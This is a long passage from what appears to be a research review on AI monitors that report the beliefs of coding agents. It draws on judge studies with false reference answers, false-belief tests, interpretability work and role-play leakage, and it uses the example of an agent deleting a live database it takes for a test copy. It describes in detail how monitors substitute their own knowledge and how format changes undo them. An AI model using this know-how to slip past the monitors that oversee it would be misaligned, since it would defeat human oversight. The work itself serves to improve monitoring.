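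These tests mostly ask a model to repeat a false claim, but a monitor often has to work out what follows from one. An agent that thinks `sorted()` rearranges a list in place will expect the first item to be the smallest. To predict this, the monitor has to reason from a premise it knows is false. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models generally struggled with multi-step questions of this kind and often used only their stored knowledge.

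Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal which source it will use. In a second study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata compared cases in which the same model accepted a false claim under one instruction and rejected it under another. He removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored the similarity of the remaining reasoning, with 1 meaning identical. Pairs with opposite answers scored 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, but it rejected the false claim that he was a politician in only one of those cases and accepted it in the other. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o wrote reliably different reasoning when its answer changed.

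### Thirteen judges and a false answer key

Companies and researchers often use a language model as a judge to grade another model's answers against a reference answer. This is the closest text-only task to a monitor's, because the judge has to apply the reference answer even when it disagrees with it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges by giving them false references.

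Each item in their test has five parts, (q, rₒ, rₛ, cₒ, cₛ). Here q is a question, rₒ the original reference and rₛ a false one swapped in for it. The last two parts are candidate answers written as full sentences, cₒ agreeing with the original reference and cₛ with the swapped one. In one item, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four grading tasks:

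| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (rₒ) | Shere Khan (cₒ) | Correct |
| Shere Khan (rₒ) | Bing Russell (cₛ) | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell (rₛ) | Bing Russell (cₛ) | Correct |
| Bing Russell (rₛ) | Shere Khan (cₒ) | Incorrect |

With N questions, a judge gives 2N verdicts on original references and 2N on swapped ones. Its accuracy on each set, ACCₒ and ACCₛ, is the number of right verdicts divided by 2N. Lee and colleagues call the difference the reference-polarity accuracy gap:

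RPAG = ACCₒ − ACCₛ

A judge that always applied the reference would have a gap of zero. One that ignored the reference and graded by the truth would score 100% with original references and 0% with swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A judge that rejected every answer whenever the reference looked wrong would score 50% on the swapped set.

The worst results came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. A random swap replaces the correct reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. The last two columns break down judges' errors with swapped references.

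| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Rejected the answer that matched the reference | Accepted the true answer against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 7.3% | 76.0% |
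| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o's accuracy halved, mostly because it rejected false answers that matched the swapped reference. It usually rejected the true answer too, as the reference required, so most of the drop did not come from grading by the truth. In effect, it accepted an answer only if the answer was true and matched the reference. A monitor that did the same might attribute neither the false belief nor the true one to the agent.

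The thinking versions, which reason at length before they answer, rarely made that mistake. Their main error was accepting the true answer even though the reference contradicted it, which is much closer to substitution. The small Qwen-3-4B did this 8.8% of the time without thinking and 76.0% with it. This change is not visible in overall accuracy, which rose only slightly, from 54.7% to 58.3%.

Such errors can also happen when nobody has tampered with the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the only mistake, the judge ignored its reference and used its own knowledge to accept an answer to a different reading of the question. The low error rate may partly reflect that the reference and the judge's knowledge usually agree on ordinary questions.

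### What makes a judge ignore the reference

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to parametric knowledge, and they tested this with a control. They found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly vanished, so swapping the reference does not by itself confuse judges.

The control supports only the conclusion that judges can apply a reference they don't find clearly wrong. On these questions the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that always favoured its own answer should have done worse with that reference. The judges did about equally well with both references, most likely because they hold weak beliefs about questions they get wrong, or recognise the right answer once they see it. In one example the two answers were "separationism" and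 "secularism", which are easy to confuse.

Other comparisons fit that conclusion. Random swaps caused larger gaps than plausible swaps, which used believable wrong answers written by GPT-5. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible ones. Gaps were also smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge has less reason to rely on what it learned in training.

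Every judge had a larger gap when Lee and colleagues swapped in the names of very famous people than when they used obscure names. What a judge learned in training can rule out Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but it may not rule out a stranger. Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse, with models adopting a famous substitute more often than an obscure one. Their models had to produce the name, which is probably easier when the name is familiar, whereas a judge only has to accept or reject it.

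Larger judges were not consistently better. With random swaps on SciQ, the gap for the Qwen-2.5 models grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. For Llama-3.1, it shrank from 48.0 points at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion. A bigger model may follow instructions better, but it has also learned more facts that can conflict with the reference.

Lee and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with prompts, using only GPT-4o. These are the gaps in percentage points on SciQ:

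| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned answers | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped most with random swaps but left a large gap. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible references and hurt with absurd ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and in all 50 the judge had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the candidate wrong for matching the reference.

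An instruction to use only the document worked every time for Jeripity Venkata but, oddly, only partly here. The two studies used different models, but they also asked the models different questions. Jeripity Venkata asked for an answer, while a judge has to decide whether an answer is "correct", which can lead it to consider the truth. Developers can avoid this ambiguity in a monitor by asking "What does the agent take this database to be?" and asking about correctness separately.

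### From judges to monitors

Some of this should carry over to monitors. If an agent writes "this is a test copy", a monitor that knows this is false is in much the same position as a judge given a false reference. It sees the agent's answer but believes a different one. A model that can't apply a false answer it has been told to accept is unlikely to do better when it must first work out what that answer is.

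The largest difference between grading against a reference and monitoring an agent is how the model finds the answer. A judge receives a labeled reference and instructions to grade by it. A monitor may see only a delete command and a missing backup, and it has to infer what the agent must believe for the deletion to make sense. With no stated answer to copy, the monitor is more likely to rely on its own knowledge. Good results from judges therefore don't establish that a monitor will infer a false belief correctly.

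Two other differences should make the monitor's task easier. Agents' mistakes usually have an understandable cause, such as an outdated label, so they resemble plausible swaps more than random ones. The monitor can also state the truth in its verdict, whereas a judge that thinks the reference is wrong has no approved place to say so. The judge study leaves open whether a separate verdict reduces substitution.

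The reference answers in knowledge-conflict benchmarks also don't represent anyone's beliefs, so these benchmarks can't replace the false-belief tasks psychologists use to study how people attribute mistakes to others. Doing so requires keeping track of what the other person has and hasn't seen, and people are prone to the curse of knowledge, in which what they know distorts their judgment of what someone else believes.

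### Whether the problem is fading

GPT-5's largest gap in any of the eight combinations of dataset and swap type was 2.8 points. This result and the near-perfect results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on single sentences are good evidence that strong models can now apply a clearly stated false answer when told to. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and more capable models have followed it. When GPT-5 still errs on SciQ, it tends to accept the true answer, but some of these errors are ordinary grading mistakes, since it also accepted 4.8% of mismatched answers when the reference was true.

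This result may not hold for monitors in general. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points in the study by Sun and colleagues, so a good score on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Companies may also run smaller, cheaper models as monitors, and the small thinking model in the judge study was among those that most often followed the truth instead of the reference. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the text they are given.

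Researchers can also mistake a flaw in their measurements for a flaw in the models. Kochelka and colleagues scored the same outputs with two judge models. The penalty for false facts was 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, more than three times the figure with Kimi K3, which agreed better with human graders. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as a grader, marked an answer about toothache wrong because it contained dangerous advice, although the answer correctly reflected the passage. A language model used to grade belief reports could likewise mark faithful reports of false beliefs wrong.

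Training a monitor to follow the text more closely carries a risk, because the monitor also has to judge whether the text is true. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real medical trials with something absurd or dangerous, such as a bowling ball or heroin. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, how well the treatment worked. The models mostly answered as if the treatment were genuine when they had the reports, and were more often uncertain without them. Even a prompt that encouraged scepticism raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average, compared with the original trials. A monitor that accepted text this readily would correctly report that the agent believes the database is a test copy, but would wrongly mark that belief as true.

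## What false-belief tests show about language models

The standard psychological test of whether someone can attribute a mistaken belief to another person is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Somebody moves the object while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that children develop this ability between the ages of about four and six.

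In the best-known false-belief test, from 1985, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while she is out. Sally will look for it in the basket. A child who answers "the box" is making the simplest kind of substitution, reporting the marble's real location as Sally's belief. The agent that trusts the stale label is like Sally, and the monitor that has the list of live systems is like the child.

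Adults pass false-belief tests easily, but what they know still affects their judgment. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated the chance that the girl would look first in each container. Those who knew where the violin was rated that container 11 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The effect was 15 points larger when the violin was in the red container, where someone going by position might plausibly look. This effect is called the curse of knowledge. A question that asked only which container she was most likely to check first could easily have missed it.

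### How models came to pass, and what broke them

Language models began to pass false-belief tasks around 2023. Because the classic stories appear all over the internet, Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new ones, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman found that small changes to a story could make a model fail. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the character would no longer believe the label.

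That error is the reverse of substitution, because the model attributes a mistake to someone who hasn't made one. A monitor that made the same error would report that the label had misled the agent even if the agent had opened the database and seen the orders. The model may have erred partly because it lacked ordinary knowledge about the world. Keller and Eisenmann cite later work in which many of these errors disappeared once the story included the fact that people can see through a transparent bag.

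Other researchers searched systematically for stories that models would get wrong. On one such set, GPT-4o got 9% of the questions right and Llama-3.1-70B got none right, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, by Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026). They add that adults also fail some altered versions of the task, so such failures alone don't show that models and people solve it differently. Models that reason before answering seem to be more robust, which is the main finding of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026).

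In a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave Birch and Bloom's violin story to five versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% whether or not it was told where the violin was, so it showed no curse of knowledge. People in the original experiment gave that container only 59 to 71%.

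The older models made mistakes, but not the mistake people make. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12 to 35% and spread the rest across the other containers, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. GPT-4o did better when it was told the true location (about 77%) than when it wasn't (43%), which is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge would produce. Some of its wrong answers gave 100% to the container that now stood where the blue one had been.

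GPT-5's result is encouraging for monitors, but the story may have been too familiar to be a hard test. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict how people would answer, between 46 and 62% of its written reasoning mentioned research findings on such tasks. The violin's location is also an arbitrary fact that the model has just read, so nothing in its training favours the red container. A monitor may have to report a mistaken belief about something its training covers extensively, such as what `sorted()` does.

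### KaBLE and the difference between "I" and "Mary"

KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, uses facts that models have learned in training. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues built it from 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics. Half are true, and half are versions that the team made false by changing a detail. Each sentence appears in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. In some tasks, the model judges whether the sentence is true. In others, it reads that someone believes or knows what the sentence says, and answers a question about that person's state of mind.

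Language models are much less accurate about false beliefs when the believer is the user rather than someone else. In a 2024 preprint, models were right about third-person false beliefs ("Mary believes that...") 80.7% of the time and about first-person ones ("I believe that...") 54.4% of the time. The final version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 24 models. Among these, GPT-4o and later models averaged 95% on third-person false beliefs and 62.6% on first-person ones, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*.

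The tested models were less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones. According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), newer models' accuracy on third-person beliefs fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for older models. Newer models improved much less on first-person beliefs. They were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% on true first-person beliefs to 14.4% on false ones.

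Zou gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the 10% figure is a myth. The explanation is correct and would often be useful, but it doesn't answer his question.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested whether models that fail to report false beliefs lack the ability or are answering a different question. They gave KaBLE's first-person questions to ten models with publicly downloadable weights and varied the instructions. With positive verbs such as "believe" and "think", the models confirmed that the speaker held the false belief 48.3% of the time. This rose to 80.7% when an instruction forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when one required it. So the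 models could often report the belief, but they tended to answer whether the claim was true instead.

When models' written reasoning mainly checked the fact, they answered correctly for 25.1% of false beliefs, compared with 75.8% for other responses. The five largest models did well when the user claimed to be 0 to 80% confident, but their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be "100% confident". Coding agents often write with complete certainty, so a monitor may be most likely to correct an agent when the agent sounds most certain.

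A monitor normally writes about "the agent", which is the easier third-person case. It could end up in the harder case in two ways. The software might paste the agent's reasoning into the monitor's input as if a user had written it, so that "I'm sure this is a test copy" looks like a remark addressed to the monitor. Or the monitor might reply to the agent directly, as auto mode does when it explains a denial. Developers can reduce the first risk by labelling the text as the agent's and naming the agent in the question, though nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

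A monitor forbidden to fact-check at all could not tell the operator whether the other system's belief is true. The drop from 48.3% to 37.2% is another reason to ask separately what the system believes and whether that belief is true, though Nguyen and Salim's models, like the judges given false references, had no separate place to put a correction. Their study also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, and KaBLE's "newer" group starts in May 2024, so neither study shows how the strongest current models behave.

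### Working out a belief and what follows from it

KaBLE also makes the monitor's task look easier than it is, because each question states the belief. A monitor often has to infer the belief from what the agent has seen and then predict what the agent will do, and models are worse at this.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a gap between models' ability to infer what a character is aware of and their ability to use that to predict or judge the character's behaviour. The gap persists in newer models. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested whether models could predict a character's action from what the character knew, and most did little better than chance. The best, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, scored around 0.7, compared with 0.92 for people. Longer reasoning did not clearly improve scores.

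A model can also give the correct final answer while being wrong about who knew what. *OmniToM* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, explicitly describe the beliefs in a story. Their accuracy on whether the relevant characters had access to a piece of information ranged from 56 to 75%. In some cases a model answered every question about the story correctly but still recorded that an absent character knew about the event. A monitor that did this could report the right belief but give the wrong evidence for it, and an operator who relied on that evidence to trace the mistake would look in the wrong place.

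### How a model keeps track of who saw what

Looking inside models helps explain why they can pass these tests and still default to the truth. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used a story about a barista called Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking, so she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. They trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to predict whether a statement such as "The pitcher contains oat milk" was true according to the character and whether it was true in reality.

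Many attention heads encoded the all-knowing reader's view. Most heads predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but one group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The model therefore represented both views, though far more of its heads tracked reality. It answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and 33% when it was false.

Zhu and colleagues then altered the activations while the model was answering. Pushing them towards "true for the character" changed almost nothing, but pushing them towards "true for the character and false in reality" doubled accuracy on false beliefs to 66%, though accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it shows that the model's answers depend on something along the second direction.

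*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces step by step how language models track characters' beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In the test stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills his with beer, Carla fills hers with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains.

As the model reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the character's and container's marks alongside the drink they belong to. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to look back to where it stored the same pair, and retrieves the mark for "second drink". It then uses that mark to look back again and retrieve the word "coffee".

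To check this, the researchers copied activations from a second story into the first when the model was about to answer. In the second story the correct answer was "tea", which was also the first drink mentioned. Copying from late layers made the model answer "tea", as expected if those layers already held the word itself. Copying from somewhat earlier layers made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink mentioned in the original one. The earlier layers evidently held the drink's position in the order of mention, but not yet the word.

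The model uses a similar step to track what the characters can see. If a sentence in the story establishes that Bob can observe Carla, the model marks that sentence and looks back to it when asked about Bob, which lets it use what Carla did. Without such a sentence, the correct answer to a question about what Bob believes is in Carla's container is that he doesn't know. The model is thus going back to the text for what each character did or saw, which is roughly what a faithful monitor should do with an agent's log. But the evidence comes only from very simple stories, and only from cases where the model answered correctly.

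The wording of the question seems to determine whether a model reports a belief or reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of the activations held the colour to be reported without marking it as belief or reality. Altering that part changed answers about the real cup as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A separate part, active at the question, selected which colour the model reported. When the prompt ended only with "The cup is", the model completed it with the real colour.

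If monitors work the same way, a question has to mention the agent to get the agent's view. A form field labelled only "Database status" could cause substitution even in a monitor that tracks the agent's belief accurately. This inference comes from 7-billion-parameter models and one-sentence stories about coloured cups, but it would be easy to test.

The mechanisms language models use to track false beliefs may not be specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues compared three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B: a character's outdated belief, an outdated photograph, and a Python copy of a list that keeps its old value after the original changes. Largely the same attention heads detected the mismatch in all three. To test whether the heads worked the same way across tasks, the researchers took the change in activations that marked an outdated photograph and added it to the model's activations on the belief stories.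 This shifted the model's answers about as much as the change taken from belief stories did. Transfer to and from code was weaker.

That is mildly good news for monitoring, because a monitor doesn't have to treat an AI agent as a person to represent it as out of date, and the agent's stale label is much like an old photograph. But the stories in these experiments state the real situation in the text, and the colours and drinks are arbitrary, so they show how a model keeps two pieces of its input apart. They provide little evidence about what happens when one of the two is a fact the model learned in training, as in KaBLE. In Pythia-1B, a very small model, *Mechanist* (2026) found one attention head that handles beliefs attributed to other people and three others that handle the speaker's own. If larger models have a similar division, it might help explain KaBLE's gap between "Mary" and "I".

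### Speaking for someone who knows less

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models that are given the answer but must not use it. Games and simulations often give a language model a full record of a scene, including what one character can and can't perceive, and have it speak as that character. A monitor that receives both the agent's log and the list of live systems has a similar problem.

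In one scene, a volunteer called Mira Sen is near Alex when he says that the glove is in the church, but the record marks his words as inaudible to her. A companion then asks Mira what she has found out. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model speaking as Mira, answered that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church. When asked in a separate call whether Mira had heard him, the same model correctly answered no.

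A character might also name the right place by luck, so Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin that changes only the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. The fact in the scene being scored is the target, and the one in its twin is the foil. For each reply, net use is

D = I(target) − I(foil)

where I is 1 if the reply names that object or place and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang averages D over all replies and gives it in percentage points. If Mira always guesses "the church", she scores +1 in the first scene and −1 in its twin, and the guesses cancel. If she names the church in one and the stairwell in the other, she scores +1 both times, which can only happen if the hidden fact is reaching her answer. The same idea can serve as a general test for monitors.

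Zhang tested 11 open-weight models on scenes in which the character either overhears a language the record doesn't list as one they know or is out of earshot. Net use was 66.7 points for the unknown language and 72.2 for unheard speech. Misreading the record explains little of this. Ten of the 11 models correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand the language, and net use in those scenes was 68.4 points. For unheard speech, two models often misread the record. Occasionally a single reply contradicted itself, as when a character said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

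Models used the hidden content even when the question didn't ask for it. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, and about 50 when the companion asked only what to do next. Models also used actions the character couldn't see and other people's private messages. When characters had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for the unknown language rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion, perhaps because the smallest models made less use of anything they read.

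Most of the proprietary models did far better. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the scenes above. The last two cover unheard speech in a second, sparser input format. The first of these uses the format as Zhang wrote it, and the second takes its system prompt, character description, scene record layout and question wording from the original format. All figures are net use in percentage points.

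| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Second format | Second format, features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

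In the original scenes, five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked information the character wasn't supposed to know. They used what the character was allowed to know in about 99% of control scenes, so they weren't just refusing to talk. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked more often, but raising its reasoning effort cut its net use of speech in a language the character didn't know from 26.0 to 3.0 points. Among seven open-weight models, reasoning made no difference on average to how they handled such speech, and it made one model considerably worse.

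The last two columns show why testing a monitor in a single format is risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked perfect in the second format but leaked at 21.4 points after changes unrelated to what the character could hear. Among open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to about 60 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, and Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 when he changed only the character description. A company that reorganised its agents' logs could likewise undo a monitor's good behaviour without noticing.

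Zhang suggests that models leak information a character doesn't have partly because they were trained on fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what a character failed to notice, so the training data contains many scenes written with knowledge the characters lack. In support of this, models leaked nearly as much when they wrote the character's line from the author's position as when they played the character.

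Most models did well on separate questions such as whether Mira heard Alex. These questions are closer to a monitor's task because they require the model to report on a character rather than speak as one. It may therefore be safer to have a monitor describe what the agent believes than answer as the agent would. The risk returns when an operator asks what the agent will do next, because the monitor then has to reason from the agent's limited knowledge, and the hidden facts influenced that kind of choice in the search test.

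### Restricting what the model sees

Prompts reduced the leak but did not reliably stop it. Asking a model to list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list cut net use of the hidden facts by 64.7% on average. But several models included the hidden facts in the list. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 91% of its lists for speech in a language the character did not know.

Filtering the input before it reached the model was the remedy that worked. Zhang's "character view" keeps every event the character can perceive and replaces each of the others with the part the character can observe. If Alex hides a glove out of sight, the input says only that he appears to put something away. Across the 11 open-weight models, mean net use of hidden information fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still used what they were allowed to know. Deleting the hidden events also prevented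 the characters from using them, but the characters then mentioned the observable part, such as Alex putting something away, in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% with the character view.

Twin scenes differ only in the hidden fact, so once the filter removes that fact, the model receives the same input for both. Its replies therefore can't depend on the fact, and any guesses about it cancel out in the average. The result doesn't require the model to be good at withholding information or reasoning about other minds.

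Filtering requires an accurate record of what the character can perceive. An AI agent's log already contains part of that record, namely which files the agent opened and what each command returned. In the database example, software could remove the list of live systems, which the agent never read, and keep the settings file with its outdated label.

Without the list, the monitor would have no correct answer to substitute for the agent's belief, but it also couldn't judge whether that belief was true. A company could run two copies of the monitor, one that is given only what the agent saw and reports the agent's belief, and another that is given the list and judges whether the belief is true. This would cost more and appears to be untested.

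Even with two copies, the filter can't remove knowledge learned in training, such as what `sorted()` does. Zhang's scenes avoid this difficulty because training data can't show where Alex left a glove. The log is also an imperfect record of what the agent knows, since the agent has knowledge from training too and may have overlooked a line in a file it opened.

A restricted monitor can also report the agent's belief correctly for the wrong reason. Because it has read only the same stale label as the agent, it will probably also believe that the database is a test copy. If it then reports its own belief as the agent's, the report will be correct and nobody will notice the mistake. The mistake would show only if the agent drew a different conclusion from the same evidence, for example by distrusting the label.

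## When activation readers answer from their own knowledge

A monitor that sees only what the agent saw still has to infer how the agent interpreted it. An activation reader seems more direct because its input is the agent's own computation. Suppose the agent that misunderstands Python's `sorted()` writes `sorted(prices)` and then treats `prices[0]` as the lowest price. A reader might find the mistaken belief in the agent's activations even if the agent never wrote it down.

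But the reader could also recognise from the activations that the agent has just written `sorted(prices)`, and then explain what the function does. This would be text inversion, because the reader would be answering only from the text it recovered, and it would be reporting its own knowledge of Python instead of the agent's belief.

### How a reader learns to answer questions

The simplest readers need no training. In a method called Patchscopes, researchers take an activation from the subject, insert it into a copy of the same model in place of a word, and let the copy continue the text. The results are erratic, so later researchers trained the copy on examples with known answers.

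In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the standard way to make such examples. They put an instruction, such as one to act like a pirate, before an ordinary message and ran both through the subject. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. Pan and colleagues then inserted the subject's activations and one of the questions into a copy of the subject, and fine-tuned the copy to give the known answer. When the activations come only from the ordinary message, the copy never receives the instruction, so it has to find the traces the instruction left in them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the resulting data as triplets of activation, question and answer, and the method as limited by how well the learned mapping generalises.

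Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this recipe to make readers that can answer any question about a model's activations. The input to an oracle gives the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder symbols, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds one of the subject's activations to the oracle's own:

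h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at that position, v is the subject's activation, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the two parts equally large, whichever layer v came from.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Kind of example | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Given activations from a stretch of web text or chat, write the words just before or after it |
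| Classification | 336,000 | Answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a review is negative |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer LatentQA's questions about the instructions the subject received |

The first kind makes up 60% of the training and rewards the oracle for reconstructing text near the activation. Karvonen and colleagues kept the words the oracle had to predict separate from the words whose activations it received, so it couldn't simply copy them. An oracle trained this way should still be good at text inversion.

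The classification examples have a problem more specific to belief reports. Two of the seven datasets, with 96,000 examples between them, consist of statements to judge true or false. If the subject has read "The city of Paris is in Italy", the oracle should answer that the statement is false. The label comes from the dataset and doesn't depend on whether the subject accepts the statement. So when the subject is mistaken, these examples reward the oracle for giving the truth. That is suitable training for judging whether statements are true, but the oracle might carry the habit over to questions about what the subject believes.

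### What a reader can answer from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the usual tests of readers require any access to the subject. They used a set of questions from earlier studies that covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or the company that makes a product. They tested Patchscopes and a reader trained on LatentQA. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the subject's input text and the question, with no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers:

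| Model | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither kind of reader beat the model that had only the text, so a good score on these questions is no evidence that a reader got anything more than the name of the country or product from the activations. The readers must have got at least the name from the activations, because they didn't receive the text.

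Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained another copy of Llama on up to 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the subject's input from its activations at layer 15. With the activations for every word, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the input. With only one activation, the copy kept the structure of a sentence but changed the details. For example, it changed a film's release date from May 2, 2003 to September 14, 2004.

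Next they gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary model and asked it the same questions, which it answered correctly 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained reader. So a two-step procedure that discards the activations after recovering the text did as well as a reader that has them throughout.

Text inversion can still lead a monitor to a correct report. If a reader recovers the words "test copy" from the activations of an agent that has read the stale label, and reports that the agent takes the database for a test copy, the report is correct. But the operator could have got the same answer more easily from the agent's log. The reader is worth using only where the text doesn't settle what the agent believes, and there a reader that relies on text inversion has to supply the rest of its answer from its own knowledge.

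### Facts that only the subject has learned

To find out where the answers come from when the text doesn't contain them, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and taught their details to the subject but not to the reader. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. The subject learned these from 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. The researchers then gave the subject only the words "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the reader about that person.

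This test, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the basic one, the details fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the researchers dealt the details out again at random, so the same man comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. These are the scores of the reader trained on LatentQA, with Llama as both subject and reader:

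| Detail | PersonaQA | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
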